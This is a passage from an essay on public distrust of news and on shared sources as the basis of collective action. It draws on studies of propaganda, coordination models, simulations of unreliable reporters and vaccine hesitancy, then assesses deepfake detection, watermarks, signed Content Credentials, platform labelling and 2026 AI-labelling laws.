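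Studies of Russian audiences describe something closer to general distrust. Joanna Szostek's *News Media Repertoires and Strategic Narrative Reception* (2018) is about university students in Moscow. Many were sceptical of the news, including state media, but some of these sceptics still accepted the state's story that the West was hostile to Russia. Maxim Alyukov held focus groups with Russian television viewers about the conflict in Ukraine for *Making Sense of the News in an Authoritarian Regime* (2022). The viewers could often see that the coverage was manipulative, but most weren't interested enough in politics to put together an alternative account.

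These viewers could stop trusting television and still believe what it had taught them, like an American who gave up on the news in 2002 but still thought Iraq had banned weapons. Some may also have hidden their opposition from researchers, which would make them look more passive than they are.

### Whether distrust weakens a regime's propaganda too

A government does lose a useful tool when nobody believes its media. The radio studies from Rwanda and Germany suggest that some people acted on propaganda because they believed it, and would have done less harm if they hadn't believed it. If the Russians who trusted state media in Shirikov's experiments became as cynical as Szostek's students, the government would probably find it harder to keep them enthusiastic about a war.

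In Huang's later experiments in China, reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), reading crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest. Huang thinks this may hurt the regime in the long run, because people who are quiet only out of fear could turn on it once it looks weak.

If people stopped believing both sides, an authoritarian government would be weakened, but the opposition would lose most of its power. A government that nobody believes can still pay its soldiers and arrest people. Its opponents usually have no police or budget, and depend on people believing what they say about a stolen election or a massacre.

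The reply is much stronger when people distrust the state but trust another source. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government waited two days before announcing an accident, and then said very little. Many Soviet citizens learned more from foreign radio stations. Someone who distrusted Moscow but believed those broadcasts could learn that a radioactive cloud had spread across Europe, and could then keep her children indoors. If she had distrusted the foreign stations too, she might have suspected that the government was hiding something, but she wouldn't have known what it was or what to do about it.

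## Why public knowledge needs sources that people share

A mother who heard about the radioactive cloud in 1986 could protect her children without anyone else's help. In many public decisions, however, what a person should do depends on what she expects other people to do, and therefore on what she thinks they believe. The main objection to universal distrust is that even if everyone somehow formed accurate beliefs, they might still be unable to act together, because none of them could be sure what the others believed.

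### Common knowledge and a disputed election

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Public knowledge, the facts that people can rely on together when they argue and make decisions, often requires something close to this.

Suppose the count in a close election was honest. Supporters of both candidates have gathered outside parliament, and each side has to decide whether to go home. The table shows how good the result is for a side, depending on what the other side does.

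| | Other side goes home | Other side stays |
|---|---|---|
| Go home | 3 | 0 |
| Stay | 2 | 1 |

A peaceful handover is best for everyone, but a side that goes home while its opponents stay may lose the building to them. Let *p* be the chance that the other side goes home. Going home is worth 3*p* on average, and staying is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so going home is better only if *p* is above 0.5.

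Now suppose the losing candidate's supporters all know the count was honest, because each has a friend who helped with it. The two sides have no source they both believe, so the winners can't tell what the losers know. They think there is only a 40% chance that the losers will accept the result and leave. For the winners, staying is worth 1.4 and going home is worth 1.2, so they stay. The losers expect this and stay too. Everyone is right about who won, but each side ends up with 1 instead of 3.

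Private messages may not solve the problem. If someone tells the winners that the losers accept the result, the losers may not know about the message. They would then still expect the winners to stay, so they would stay too. A second message could tell the losers about the first, but the winners might not know about the second. An announcement that both sides believe, and that each side sees the other hear, removes all these doubts at once. An electoral commission can make such an announcement, and so can the losing candidate by conceding.

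If everyone distrusts every source, the announcement changes nothing. It also does little for a voter who trusts the commission but thinks hardly anyone else does.

In practice people don't need endless levels of knowledge. Each side in this example only has to be a little more than 50% sure of the other, and it might become that sure by watching its opponents start to leave. Many decisions don't require coordination at all. Someone who reads that a manufacturer has recalled her baby's milk can throw it away whatever her neighbours believe. So the objection applies to decisions people have to make together, which include most of politics.

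### Farrell and Schneier on democracies and autocracies

Political scientist Henry Farrell and computer security expert Bruce Schneier apply this idea to whole political systems in *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018). They write in their summary of the paper, *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), that they wanted to explain why the same kind of disinformation makes Russia's government more stable but the United States less so.

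They distinguish common political knowledge, which people broadly agree on, from contested political knowledge, which people don't. This sense of "common" is looser than the strict definition above, since people can agree without knowing that they agree. Democracies and autocracies need people to agree about different things.

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| What people need to agree on | How elections and government work, who the parties are and what they stand for | Who is in charge and what the rulers want |
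| What can stay uncertain or disputed | Who will govern next and which policies are best | Which opposition groups exist, how popular they are and who might join them |

Tunisia before the Arab Spring is one of their examples. The government made everyone support it in public, so people who hated it couldn't tell how many others did too. They could find out on Facebook. When an incident set off a protest, they quickly organised mass demonstrations. Many Tunisians had been right about their government for years, but they could do little about it until they knew others agreed.

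Spreading doubt about everyone helps an autocrat because potential opponents can't tell whom to join. In a democracy, people can also come to doubt election results, the census, or whether the participants in a political argument are real.

Farrell and Schneier offer an explanation, but they don't measure how much doubt a democracy can survive, which may be a lot. After the 2020 American election, most Republicans told pollsters that Joe Biden hadn't won legitimately, and a crowd stormed the Capitol. Biden still took office, because the courts and the officials who ran the election upheld the result. A democracy can perhaps survive widespread doubt for a while if the people with the power to overturn an election agree about who won it. Farrell and Schneier also recommend strengthening public confidence in democratic institutions, which is good advice only where the institutions deserve that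 confidence.

Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, describes how quickly events can move when people share no source. In October 2023, reports that Israel had attacked a hospital in Gaza spread around the world within hours and led to protests, violence and the cancellation of a summit. Evidence about the explosion accumulated over the following days, but many people disbelieved both the evidence and those who supplied it.

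### Simulated doctors who know that some reports are false

Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, tested whether enough evidence would eventually bring people together anyway. They simulated a community that learns from its members' reports, and they suggest thinking of the members as doctors. An old drug cures half of all patients. The doctors know that a new one cures either 50.1% or 49.9%, but not which. The true figure is 50.1%.

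Each of the 64 doctors starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, the doctors who think the new drug is probably better each give it to 64 patients and report the results to everyone. The others use the old drug and learn nothing new from it.

The researchers then made some of the doctors unreliable. Everyone knew what share of their colleagues was reliable, but not which ones. In some simulations the unreliable doctors reported random results. In others they lied, reporting every cure as a death and every death as a cure. The community responded in one of two ways. Either everyone trusted every report completely, or everyone discounted every report according to the share *r* of reliable doctors:

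new belief = *r* × (belief if the report is true) + (1 − *r*) × (belief if the report is false)

Ball and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination. A simulation ended when all the doctors were more than 99% sure that the new drug was better, when all thought it was probably worse, or after 20,000 rounds. The table shows how often the communities that agreed were right, and the median number of rounds the correct ones needed.

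| Reliable doctors | What the others did | Right if trusting | Right if discounting | Rounds if trusting | Rounds if discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 97.8% | 97.8% | 321 | 321 |
| 75% | Reported at random | 97.2% | 97.4% | 399 | 450 |
| 50% | Reported at random | 86.2% | 97.7% | 597 | 610 |
| 25% | Reported at random | 70.0% | 96.9% | 847 | 1,315 |
| 75% | Lied | 87.2% | 97.6% | 610 | 415 |
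| 50% | Lied | 39.8% | 98.4% | 1,118 | 633 |
| 25% | Lied | 1.8% | 93.8% | 459 | 1,238 |

Trusting everyone did almost no harm when a quarter of the doctors reported at random. When three quarters of them lied, 483 of the communities that trusted everyone agreed on the wrong drug and only 9 on the right one. Communities that discounted reports were right at least 93.8% of the time.

Ball and colleagues conclude that discounting is more accurate but typically slower. Their medians show that it was slower when the unreliable doctors reported at random. When those doctors lied, discounting was faster with 75% or 50% of the doctors reliable. With 25% reliable, too few trusting communities found the truth for a useful comparison. Discounting also left more communities undecided. With three quarters of the doctors reporting at random, 43 of the 500 discounting communities had still not agreed after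 20,000 rounds, compared with 2 of the trusting ones.

These results favour caution, but the cautious doctors discounted their colleagues' reports rather than ignoring them, so they still learned from one another. Ball and colleagues didn't simulate blanket distrust, but its effect in their model is easy to work out. About half the doctors start out preferring the old drug. If they ignored their colleagues, they would never try the new one or learn that it was better. A doctor who started out 75% sure of the new drug would need several thousand rounds to become 99% sure from her own patients, and an unlucky run might make her give up first.

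### Why people can see the same evidence and stay divided

The simulated doctors have an advantage over the public because they all know how many of their colleagues are unreliable. People in a real dispute often also disagree about how many people are unreliable, and tend to think the unreliable ones are on the other side.

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) examined this in *Scientific Polarization*, using a similar model in which every report is honest. They had in mind a long dispute over Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Some doctors think that it can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that patients then need a much longer one, but most disagree. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but one regards the other as quacks, and the other thinks its critics serve industry interests.

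In the model, people trust a colleague less the further his beliefs are from their own. Let *d* be the gap between two people's beliefs, and let *m* measure how quickly trust falls as the gap grows. If someone would have given a result a probability of *P* before hearing about it, then after her colleague reports it she is this certain that it really happened:

1 − min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 − *P*)

When the two agree exactly, *d* is 0 and she is completely certain. When *d* × *m* reaches 1, her certainty equals *P*, so the report has no effect on her. If *m* is 2, for example, a person who is 40% sure of a theory ignores a colleague who is 90% sure.

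Two people can both move closer to the truth and still end up further apart in their beliefs. In one example, a woman is 60% sure that a new treatment is better, and a man is 30% sure. She tests it and gets a good result, which raises her confidence to 88%. He only half trusts her, so his rises to just 45%. The gap has grown from 30 to 43 points, and he will trust her next result even less.

Without this mistrust, every simulated community eventually agreed. With it, 50% of the simulations ended in lasting division, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on a falsehood. These shares depend on the settings O'Connor and Weatherall chose, and a single permanent holdout counted as a division. But the more mistrustful people were, the more of them ended up with false beliefs, although nobody in the model lied. Milder mistrust, with *m* at 1, only made agreement take two to three times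 as long. A follow-up, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), reports that when there are several questions, mistrust can also split the community into factions, so that people who agree on one question tend to agree on the others.

Hameleers and van der Meer (2025), in *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism for Misinformation Research*, use "epistemic polarisation" to describe opposing political camps coming to hold conflicting sets of factual beliefs. They find some hope in evidence that people still encounter sources from outside their own camp. O'Connor and Weatherall's model gives less reason for hope, because people in it divide even though everyone receives every report. Contact with other sources helps only if people give those sources some weight.

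Even people who follow the rules of probability perfectly may never agree. Suppose an outlet keeps publishing reports about a minister, and 80% of them say she is corrupt. Two readers each start 50% sure that she is. They agree that a fair outlet would accuse her 80% of the time if she were guilty and 20% if innocent, while a slanted outlet would accuse her 80% of the time either way. One reader thinks there is a 10% chance the outlet is slanted, and the other thinks 90%.

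After thousands of reports, both readers know that the outlet accuses her 80% of the time. This rules out only the possibility that she is innocent *and* the outlet is fair. The trusting reader is now 91% sure that she is guilty (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)), and the suspicious reader is 53% sure (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)). Another thousand reports from the same outlet would not change either estimate.

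Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that two people who see the same endless series of signals can end up with very different beliefs, even if they have almost no doubt about how reliable the signals are. Each may be nearly certain that he will learn the truth but that the other person won't.

Whether doubt has this effect depends on how people judge very unlikely possibilities, because these matter once the evidence is overwhelming. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who look for radioactive residue in a country suspected of building nuclear weapons. Three contaminated sites would be strong evidence of a weapons programme. If every site in the country seemed contaminated, people would start to suspect the instruments, and could then disagree about what the readings meant. If their initial doubt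 is small enough, their beliefs will be very close for a long time before they separate. So the theorem doesn't imply that a little doubt about the news soon makes agreement impossible, although the example of the minister shows that a lot of doubt can.

The two readers could make progress if a source they both trusted examined whether the outlet was slanted. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest something similar for Lyme disease, with a neutral group of researchers reviewing the evidence for both sides. If the readers distrusted every source, they would have no such reviewer.

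### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

Distrust has done measurable harm. In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a vaccination campaign there, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound and check whether they were related to him. The doctor's staff gave hepatitis B vaccines without knowing that they were working for the CIA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the scheme in July. The Pakistani Taliban then accused health workers of being CIA agents and claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

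Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured what happened next by comparing children born before the news came out with children born later, and districts where Islamist parties had strong support with districts where they had little. Parents in the districts with strong support probably heard more of the Taliban's propaganda and were readier to believe it. If something else, such as a vaccine shortage, had reduced vaccination everywhere, it should have affected both groups of districts.

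Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th percentile. Polio cases also rose, and a one-standard-deviation difference in Islamist support was associated with 0.8 more cases per district, enough to double the average number.

The decline seems to have come from parents' decisions rather than a lack of vaccinators, since health workers were about as active in both kinds of district. Parents also became less likely to take sick children to a qualified doctor. The decline in vaccination was larger for girls, which fits the rumour about sterilisation.

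The CIA had used health workers as a cover for spying, so these parents weren't irrational to suspect that a vaccinator might be working for foreigners. But they had no good evidence that the vaccine was harmful, and the disease could spread from their children to those of people who had trusted the vaccinators. The obvious remedy was for spies to stop using vaccination as a cover, and the CIA later promised to do so.

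Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found that the decline came mainly from districts where many people didn't trust or follow mainstream media. People who avoid those media rely more on religious leaders and word of mouth. This is evidence against the idea that people who disbelieve the media are safer from propaganda, although these districts may have differed from others in ways the study didn't capture. The study also can't separate the effect of the true story about the CIA from that of the false claims the Taliban added.

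### Trust and COVID-19 infections

Evidence from the pandemic covers far more people but is weaker. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared estimated infections in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, adjusting for differences such as income and population density. Countries had fewer infections where more people trusted the government, and fewer still where more people said that most people can be trusted.

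If these links were causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections. Raising them to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented 40.3%. The larger figure fits the election example, since people may be more willing to stay at home or wear a mask if they expect others to do the same. Within the United States, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also found fewer deaths where people trusted one another more.

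But Bollyky and colleagues warn that their study wasn't designed to identify causes. Trust in other people tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, and either might have spread the virus in other ways. Trust in science had no clear link with infections, and the researchers didn't include trust in the media. Their results are a reason to think that trust between citizens matters in an epidemic, but provide hardly any evidence about whether people should believe the news.

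### When shared beliefs are false

Defenders of distrust can reply that a shared falsehood may be worse than disagreement. If half of the American public had firmly disbelieved the government's claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, the country would have been more divided, but it might have avoided a war. The simulations support this. When three quarters of the doctors lied, nearly all the trusting communities agreed on the worse drug, and their patients would have been better off if the doctors had kept disagreeing.

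A source that everyone uses can also mislead everyone at once. Ball and colleagues ran another set of simulations on a real network of 1,005 people who had exchanged emails at a European research institution. The simulated members trusted every report they received. In a typical simulation with no unreliable members, the average belief in the truth took 1,250 rounds to reach 70%. It took 2,000 rounds when the ten best-connected people lied, and just as long when about a quarter of all members, chosen at random, reported random results. The researchers ran only ten simulations of each kind, so the exact numbers may not mean much.

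This reply is right that people need their common sources to be accurate. But it also implies that shared beliefs are powerful, since a false one does so much damage by leading many people to act together. And the public needs to hear a correction from someone it believes before it can give up a shared falsehood.

Another reply is that people can share too much, too soon. In similar simulations, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that groups whose members all communicate with one another reach the truth faster than loosely connected groups, but are less likely to reach it at all. A few misleading early results can persuade everyone to abandon a good theory. In a loosely connected group, somebody is more likely to miss those results and keep testing the theory.

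Zollman gives the example of stomach ulcers. A large American study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s the Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria often do cause them. If fewer scientists had heard about the 1954 study, or more of them had doubted it, someone might have made the discovery decades earlier.

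Media that tell everyone the same thing at the same time may therefore make a public less accurate, and stubborn dissenters can be useful even when they are probably wrong. But disagreement helps only if it is temporary. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that in both Zollman's models and their own, stubborn people do harm if they never respond to evidence from people they don't trust. Marshall and Warren's discovery helped patients only because other doctors eventually believed it.

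### Organised distrust

The best reply is that democracies already depend on distrust. They have auditors because treasurers may steal, and appeal courts because judges make mistakes. Opposition parties look for faults in whatever the government says. Farrell and Schneier agree that democracies use disagreement to solve problems, since rival parties have to persuade voters that their policies are better. A public that trusted its leaders completely might see no need for these checks.

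Distrust of this kind can produce common knowledge. In the example of the two crowds outside parliament, both parties might have sent observers to the count because neither trusted the other. The losing party's observers would have liked to find fraud, so if they announce that the count was honest, the announcement is convincing. It might raise the winners' estimate of the chance that the losers will go home from 40% to 80%. Going home would then be worth 2.4 to the winners, and staying 1.8. The losers can work this out and go home as well.

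The reply shows that advocates of trust are wrong to treat suspicion as a threat in itself, but it also depends on someone believing what the checkers report. If the losing party's supporters think the other side bribed their party's observers, the observers' reports won't convince them that the result was fair.

Officials who want to protect an election have to consider whether people will believe the result, as well as how secure the vote is. Farrell and Schneier make this point about democratic systems in general in *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*. After the 2020 election, Georgia recounted about five million paper ballots by hand. The state's chief election official was a Republican who had supported Trump, and the count confirmed that Biden had won there. This was about as strong as evidence from an opponent of Biden can be, but many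 of Trump's supporters still believed that he had won the state. They no longer trusted the people counting the ballots, and they had no way to count them themselves.

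## Detection, watermarks and signed records of origin

People can use a phone to check some facts about a recording in seconds. If software could reliably separate genuine recordings from fakes, they wouldn't have to choose between believing everything and believing nothing. Developers have tried looking for traces of AI in finished files, hiding watermarks in AI output, and having cameras digitally sign their pictures.

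### How well people and software spot fakes

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested people and software on the kind of photograph that people submit in small legal disputes, such as a dented car, rotten food or a receipt. They collected 200 genuine photographs, had an AI model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 matching fakes. Then 136 adults with no forensic training each judged ten genuine photographs and ten fakes. Four general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and three specialised detection programs judged all 1,400 images.

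| Judge | Fakes caught, all generators | Fakes caught, Google's best generator | Genuine photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 49% | 36% |
| Four AI models, on average | 44% | 6% | 0% |
| Best specialised detector | 9% | 11% | 2.5% at most |

People did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Across all six generators, participants were only 1.8 times as likely to call a fake image fake as to call a genuine one fake. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a photograph is fake should therefore raise that estimate only to 31% after a participant calls it fake. Participants also rejected 51% of the genuine receipts, often because of creases and warped edges that real till paper has. Their slowest answers were right less often than their fastest ones, probably because hard images took longer, so there is no evidence that looking at a picture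 for longer helps.

The AI models made the opposite mistake. They never labeled a genuine photograph fake, but they labeled 94% of the fakes from Google's best generator real, so their "real" label is almost worthless for such images. Using several models adds little, because they tended to miss the same images. All four missed the same 39% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their average score had been the same but their errors independent. A person and a model do better together because their errors differ, but most people and most models were both wrong on 15% of images.

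The exact rates are out of date because newer models and generators have appeared since. The specialised detectors use methods that are several years old, so a modern commercial detector may do better. But better generators leave fewer of the traces that people and detectors look for.

### Why a small rate of false alarms misleads

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the photographs it flags as fake. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 photographs with a detector that catches 90% of fakes, far more than any judge in the experiment, and wrongly flags 2.5% of genuine photographs.

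| Fakes among the 10,000 | Fakes flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | Chance that a flagged photograph is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 248 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 225 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 125 | 97% |

When 1% of the photographs are fake, nearly three quarters of those the detector flags are genuine. A platform that labelled every flagged photograph as AI would mostly be casting doubt on genuine ones. The same detector works well when half the photographs are fake, as in a batch that readers have already reported as suspicious.

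The AI models classified every genuine photograph correctly, but they were tested on only 200, too few to rule out this problem. A model with a true error rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of classifying all 200 correctly. With that error rate, a platform with 10,000 photographs, 1% of them fake, would still flag about 149 genuine ones.

False alarms also help liars. A minister who wants to dismiss a genuine video can run it through ten detectors. If each has a 2.5% chance of wrongly flagging it as fake, and their errors are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. If one does, she can publish that result and leave out the rest.

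### How a signed record works

A signed record avoids guessing from appearances, because it travels with the file from the start. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a group of technology and media companies. It calls the records Content Credentials, and they work like this:

1. The camera or editing program writes down facts about the file, such as when and where it made it, what edits it made, and whether it used AI.
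2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters that a formula derives from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same one.
3. It signs the facts and the hash together with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
4. It attaches the signed record to the file, along with a certificate in which another organisation confirms whose key it is.
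5. A viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature with a public key that matches the private one, and checks that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted organisations.

If someone later crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that includes the old one.

A valid signature proves that someone with the signer's private key signed this record, and that neither the record nor the file has changed since. It doesn't prove that the event happened as it appears, or that the facts in the record are true, because those are the signer's own claims. A camera will sign a picture of actors in uniform just as it would sign a picture of soldiers. A signed recording of Nayirah's false testimony would have passed every check.

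A failed check doesn't prove deception either. An editor who brightens a photograph in an old program breaks the match between the file and the hash, and many websites strip attached data when people upload pictures. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and says it doesn't want unsigned media to become a second class that everyone trusts less.

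### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive when a website removes the attached record. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. For pictures, one neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another learns to recognise those changes even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture.

A language model often has several good choices for the next word, and a text watermark uses a secret key to favor some of them. In a simplified version, the key determines a list of half of all words. An ordinary passage of 200 words would contain about 100 listed words, with a standard deviation of 7. If the watermark raises that number to 140, anyone with the key can be almost certain that it is there. In a passage of 20 words, the same watermark would produce 14 listed words instead of 10, but an ordinary passage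 of that length has 14 or more about 6% of the time. SynthID uses a more elaborate method, but it also needs enough text.

A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's AI produced or altered at least part of the content. It is not evidence that the content is false, since a reporter may have used AI to translate an accurate article. Finding no watermark shows little, because many models that people can run on their own computers don't add one, and people can remove the marks that other models add, as Tan and colleagues point out.

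Watermarks identify fakes made with ordinary commercial tools by people who don't try to remove the mark. Signatures can identify genuine footage, and anyone who wants viewers to believe that footage has good reason to leave the signature in place. Signatures are therefore more promising against determined forgers, as long as forgers can't get a trusted camera's signature on a fake.

### Cameras that sign, and a forged credential

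Signing reached ordinary phones in 2025, when Google's Pixel 10 began attaching Content Credentials to its photographs. In September 2026, Apple (2026) announced a mode for the iPhone 18 Pro in which the sensor signs the picture on capture. Apple's servers turn the signed data into a reference image that nobody can alter, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). The phone shows this image beside the ordinary photograph, so a viewer can see what an editor has changed. The feature isn't available in the European Union or China, 9to5Mac reports, and users must choose the mode before they take the picture.

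Some systems for signing records of origin have already failed. In 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer showed that the camera could sign a picture it hadn't taken. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated image with a valid credential that presents it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel's camera app. The app had the highest security rating that C2PA's testing programme awards.

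A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News argues that imperfect systems like these are worse than none. By stopping casual fakes, they would make the public more trusting and so easier to fool when a forger had enough money or power at stake to defeat the system. The commenter would prefer everyone to treat photographs like drawings.

This is a good argument against treating a credential as proof, but it doesn't show that viewers should ignore credentials. If a signed picture is ten times as likely to be genuine as an unsigned one from the same sort of account, the signature is useful evidence even though some signed pictures are fake. It is weaker evidence when the picture shows an atrocity, because an army might break a phone's security to fake one.

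### Whether labels survive uploading

Viewers rarely inspect files, so most depend on platforms to read the marks and show a label. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested this in October 2025 by posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third.

In March 2026 Indicator posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube recognised everything from OpenAI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta's AI that Instagram recognised, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. Platforms can evidently recognise AI-generated content when they read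 the kind of mark its generator uses.

These tests used generators from large companies, so platforms probably catch a smaller share of all AI content. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, but that figure doesn't show how many it missed.

Readers who want to check for themselves whether something is AI-generated have few tools. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. Anthropic marks what its newest Claude models produce, including text, but has opened its detector only to limited groups.

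Platforms also put AI labels on genuine photographs. In the Czech article *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít complains that a "Made with AI" notice can appear on a picture someone simply took with a camera.

### What people infer from a missing label

Suppose 20% of the videos in a feed are AI-made, and the platform never labels a genuine one by mistake. If it labels a third of the AI videos, an unlabelled video still has a 14% chance of being AI-made. If it labels two thirds, the chance is 8%. With Instagram's record from March, the chance is 18%, so the lack of a label there is almost no reassurance. A viewer who sees labels on some AI videos and assumes every unlabelled video is genuine is too trusting.

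Experiments suggest that people do take the absence of a warning as a sign that a headline has passed a check. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people a series of headlines, with fact-checkers' warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings made people believe those headlines less. But people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a comparison group did when it saw no warnings. In a second experiment, which asked people what they would share, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, and the effect disappeared. People then had less reason to think that an unmarked headline had been checked.

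Unlike those warnings, an AI label does not mark a claim as false. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people believe both true and false headlines less, but the effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. The Canadian video about AI fakes likewise lowered both deserved and misplaced trust.

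Damaged signed records can have the same drawback. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 Americans and Britons social media posts with information about each picture's history. This information often helped them doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that a picture combined several images. But some participants disbelieved honest pictures when the record was incomplete or invalid. Honest records will often be incomplete as long as so many programs and websites fail to preserve them.

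These results favour labelling AI content, signing genuine recordings, and explaining plainly that the origin of anything with neither mark is unknown. None of the experiments tested people who had used such a system for years, and people might learn to interpret the marks better over time.

### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to mark AI content rather than certify genuine recordings. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must add machine-readable marks to the content those systems produce, and people or organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must tell viewers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The disclosure duty for users also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a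 person has reviewed it or an editor is in control.

For systems that were on the market before 2 August, an amending law (Council of the EU, 2026) extended the deadline for adding the marks to 2 December 2026, which has just passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Companies don't have to mark content that was already circulating before August, according to another law firm, Cobalt.

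California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Lawmakers later moved its starting date to 2 August 2026. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | AI-made audio, images, video and text | AI-made audio, images and video | Data inside files of AI-made content |
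| Notices people can see | On deepfakes and some text | Providers must offer users the option | On content that could confuse the public |
| Duties of platforms | None in Article 50 | Show records of origin from 2027 | Look for marks and add labels |
| Duties of camera makers | None in Article 50 | Offer signing on new devices from 2028 | None in the measures |

California also requires the companies to offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether their system made a picture, video or recording. This would fill some of the gap that Indicator found. China requires platforms to label content as "suspected" AI if they find no mark but detect other traces of AI. That rule depends on detectors, so platforms will wrongly label some genuine recordings as suspected AI, especially where fakes are rare.

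A forger who runs a model on his own computer can ignore all these laws. The labels they require will mostly appear on the work of people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. The implied truth experiment suggests that the forger's unlabelled fakes may then look more credible. Indicator's audits took place before the European deadline in December, so they can't show whether the law has made platforms' labels more complete.

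### Whether signatures only move the question of trust

Wihbey (2025), in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, objects that a certificate is meaningless to people who distrust its issuer. He adds that many people don't understand the technology or no longer care whether a video is authentic. He argues that engineers are trying to fix a problem that lies in weak and distrusted institutions. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, supports part of this objection because it makes the signer's identity the basis for deciding what to trust.

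In *How AI Is Accelerating Our Flawed Relationship With Documentary Truth*, Grinstein (2026) concedes that records of origin "do not create trust". He describes how Starling Lab, a research group, signs recordings as close as possible to the moment of capture and registers their hashes in public ledgers stored on many computers. Anyone can then confirm that a file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, without relying only on one organisation's reputation. Once people agree on this, they can argue about what the recording means.

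Grinstein's reply works for changes made after capture, because anyone can repeat the calculation. It works less well for the capture itself, because a ledger can't show whether the light that reached the sensor came from a real street. Viewers still rely on the company that built the camera and the person who held it for that.

But a signed record can make the question of trust easier to answer by shifting it from the news agency to the camera maker. Viewers in Tehran and Washington may never agree about whether a news agency is fair, but they might agree that a Japanese camera maker hasn't helped to forge a picture of a missile, because the company has no stake in the war and would lose customers if it were caught. A certifier is most useful when both sides have a reason to believe it, as with rival observers at an election count.

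Signatures also help people who already trust some sources. The family below the dam lost least when it could tell a careful agency's footage from an anonymous account's. After strangers have copied a clip many times, viewers can no longer see who published it first, and a forger can add the agency's logo to a fake. A signature that survives copying lets viewers identify the agency's footage again. It also makes publishers accountable, because they can't easily deny releasing a false picture they signed.

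None of this would persuade someone who distrusts every source, because he doesn't trust the certifier either, and a verified name would mean nothing to him. Signatures help people trust selectively only if they already trust somebody, as the readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* did.

### The risk to anonymous witnesses

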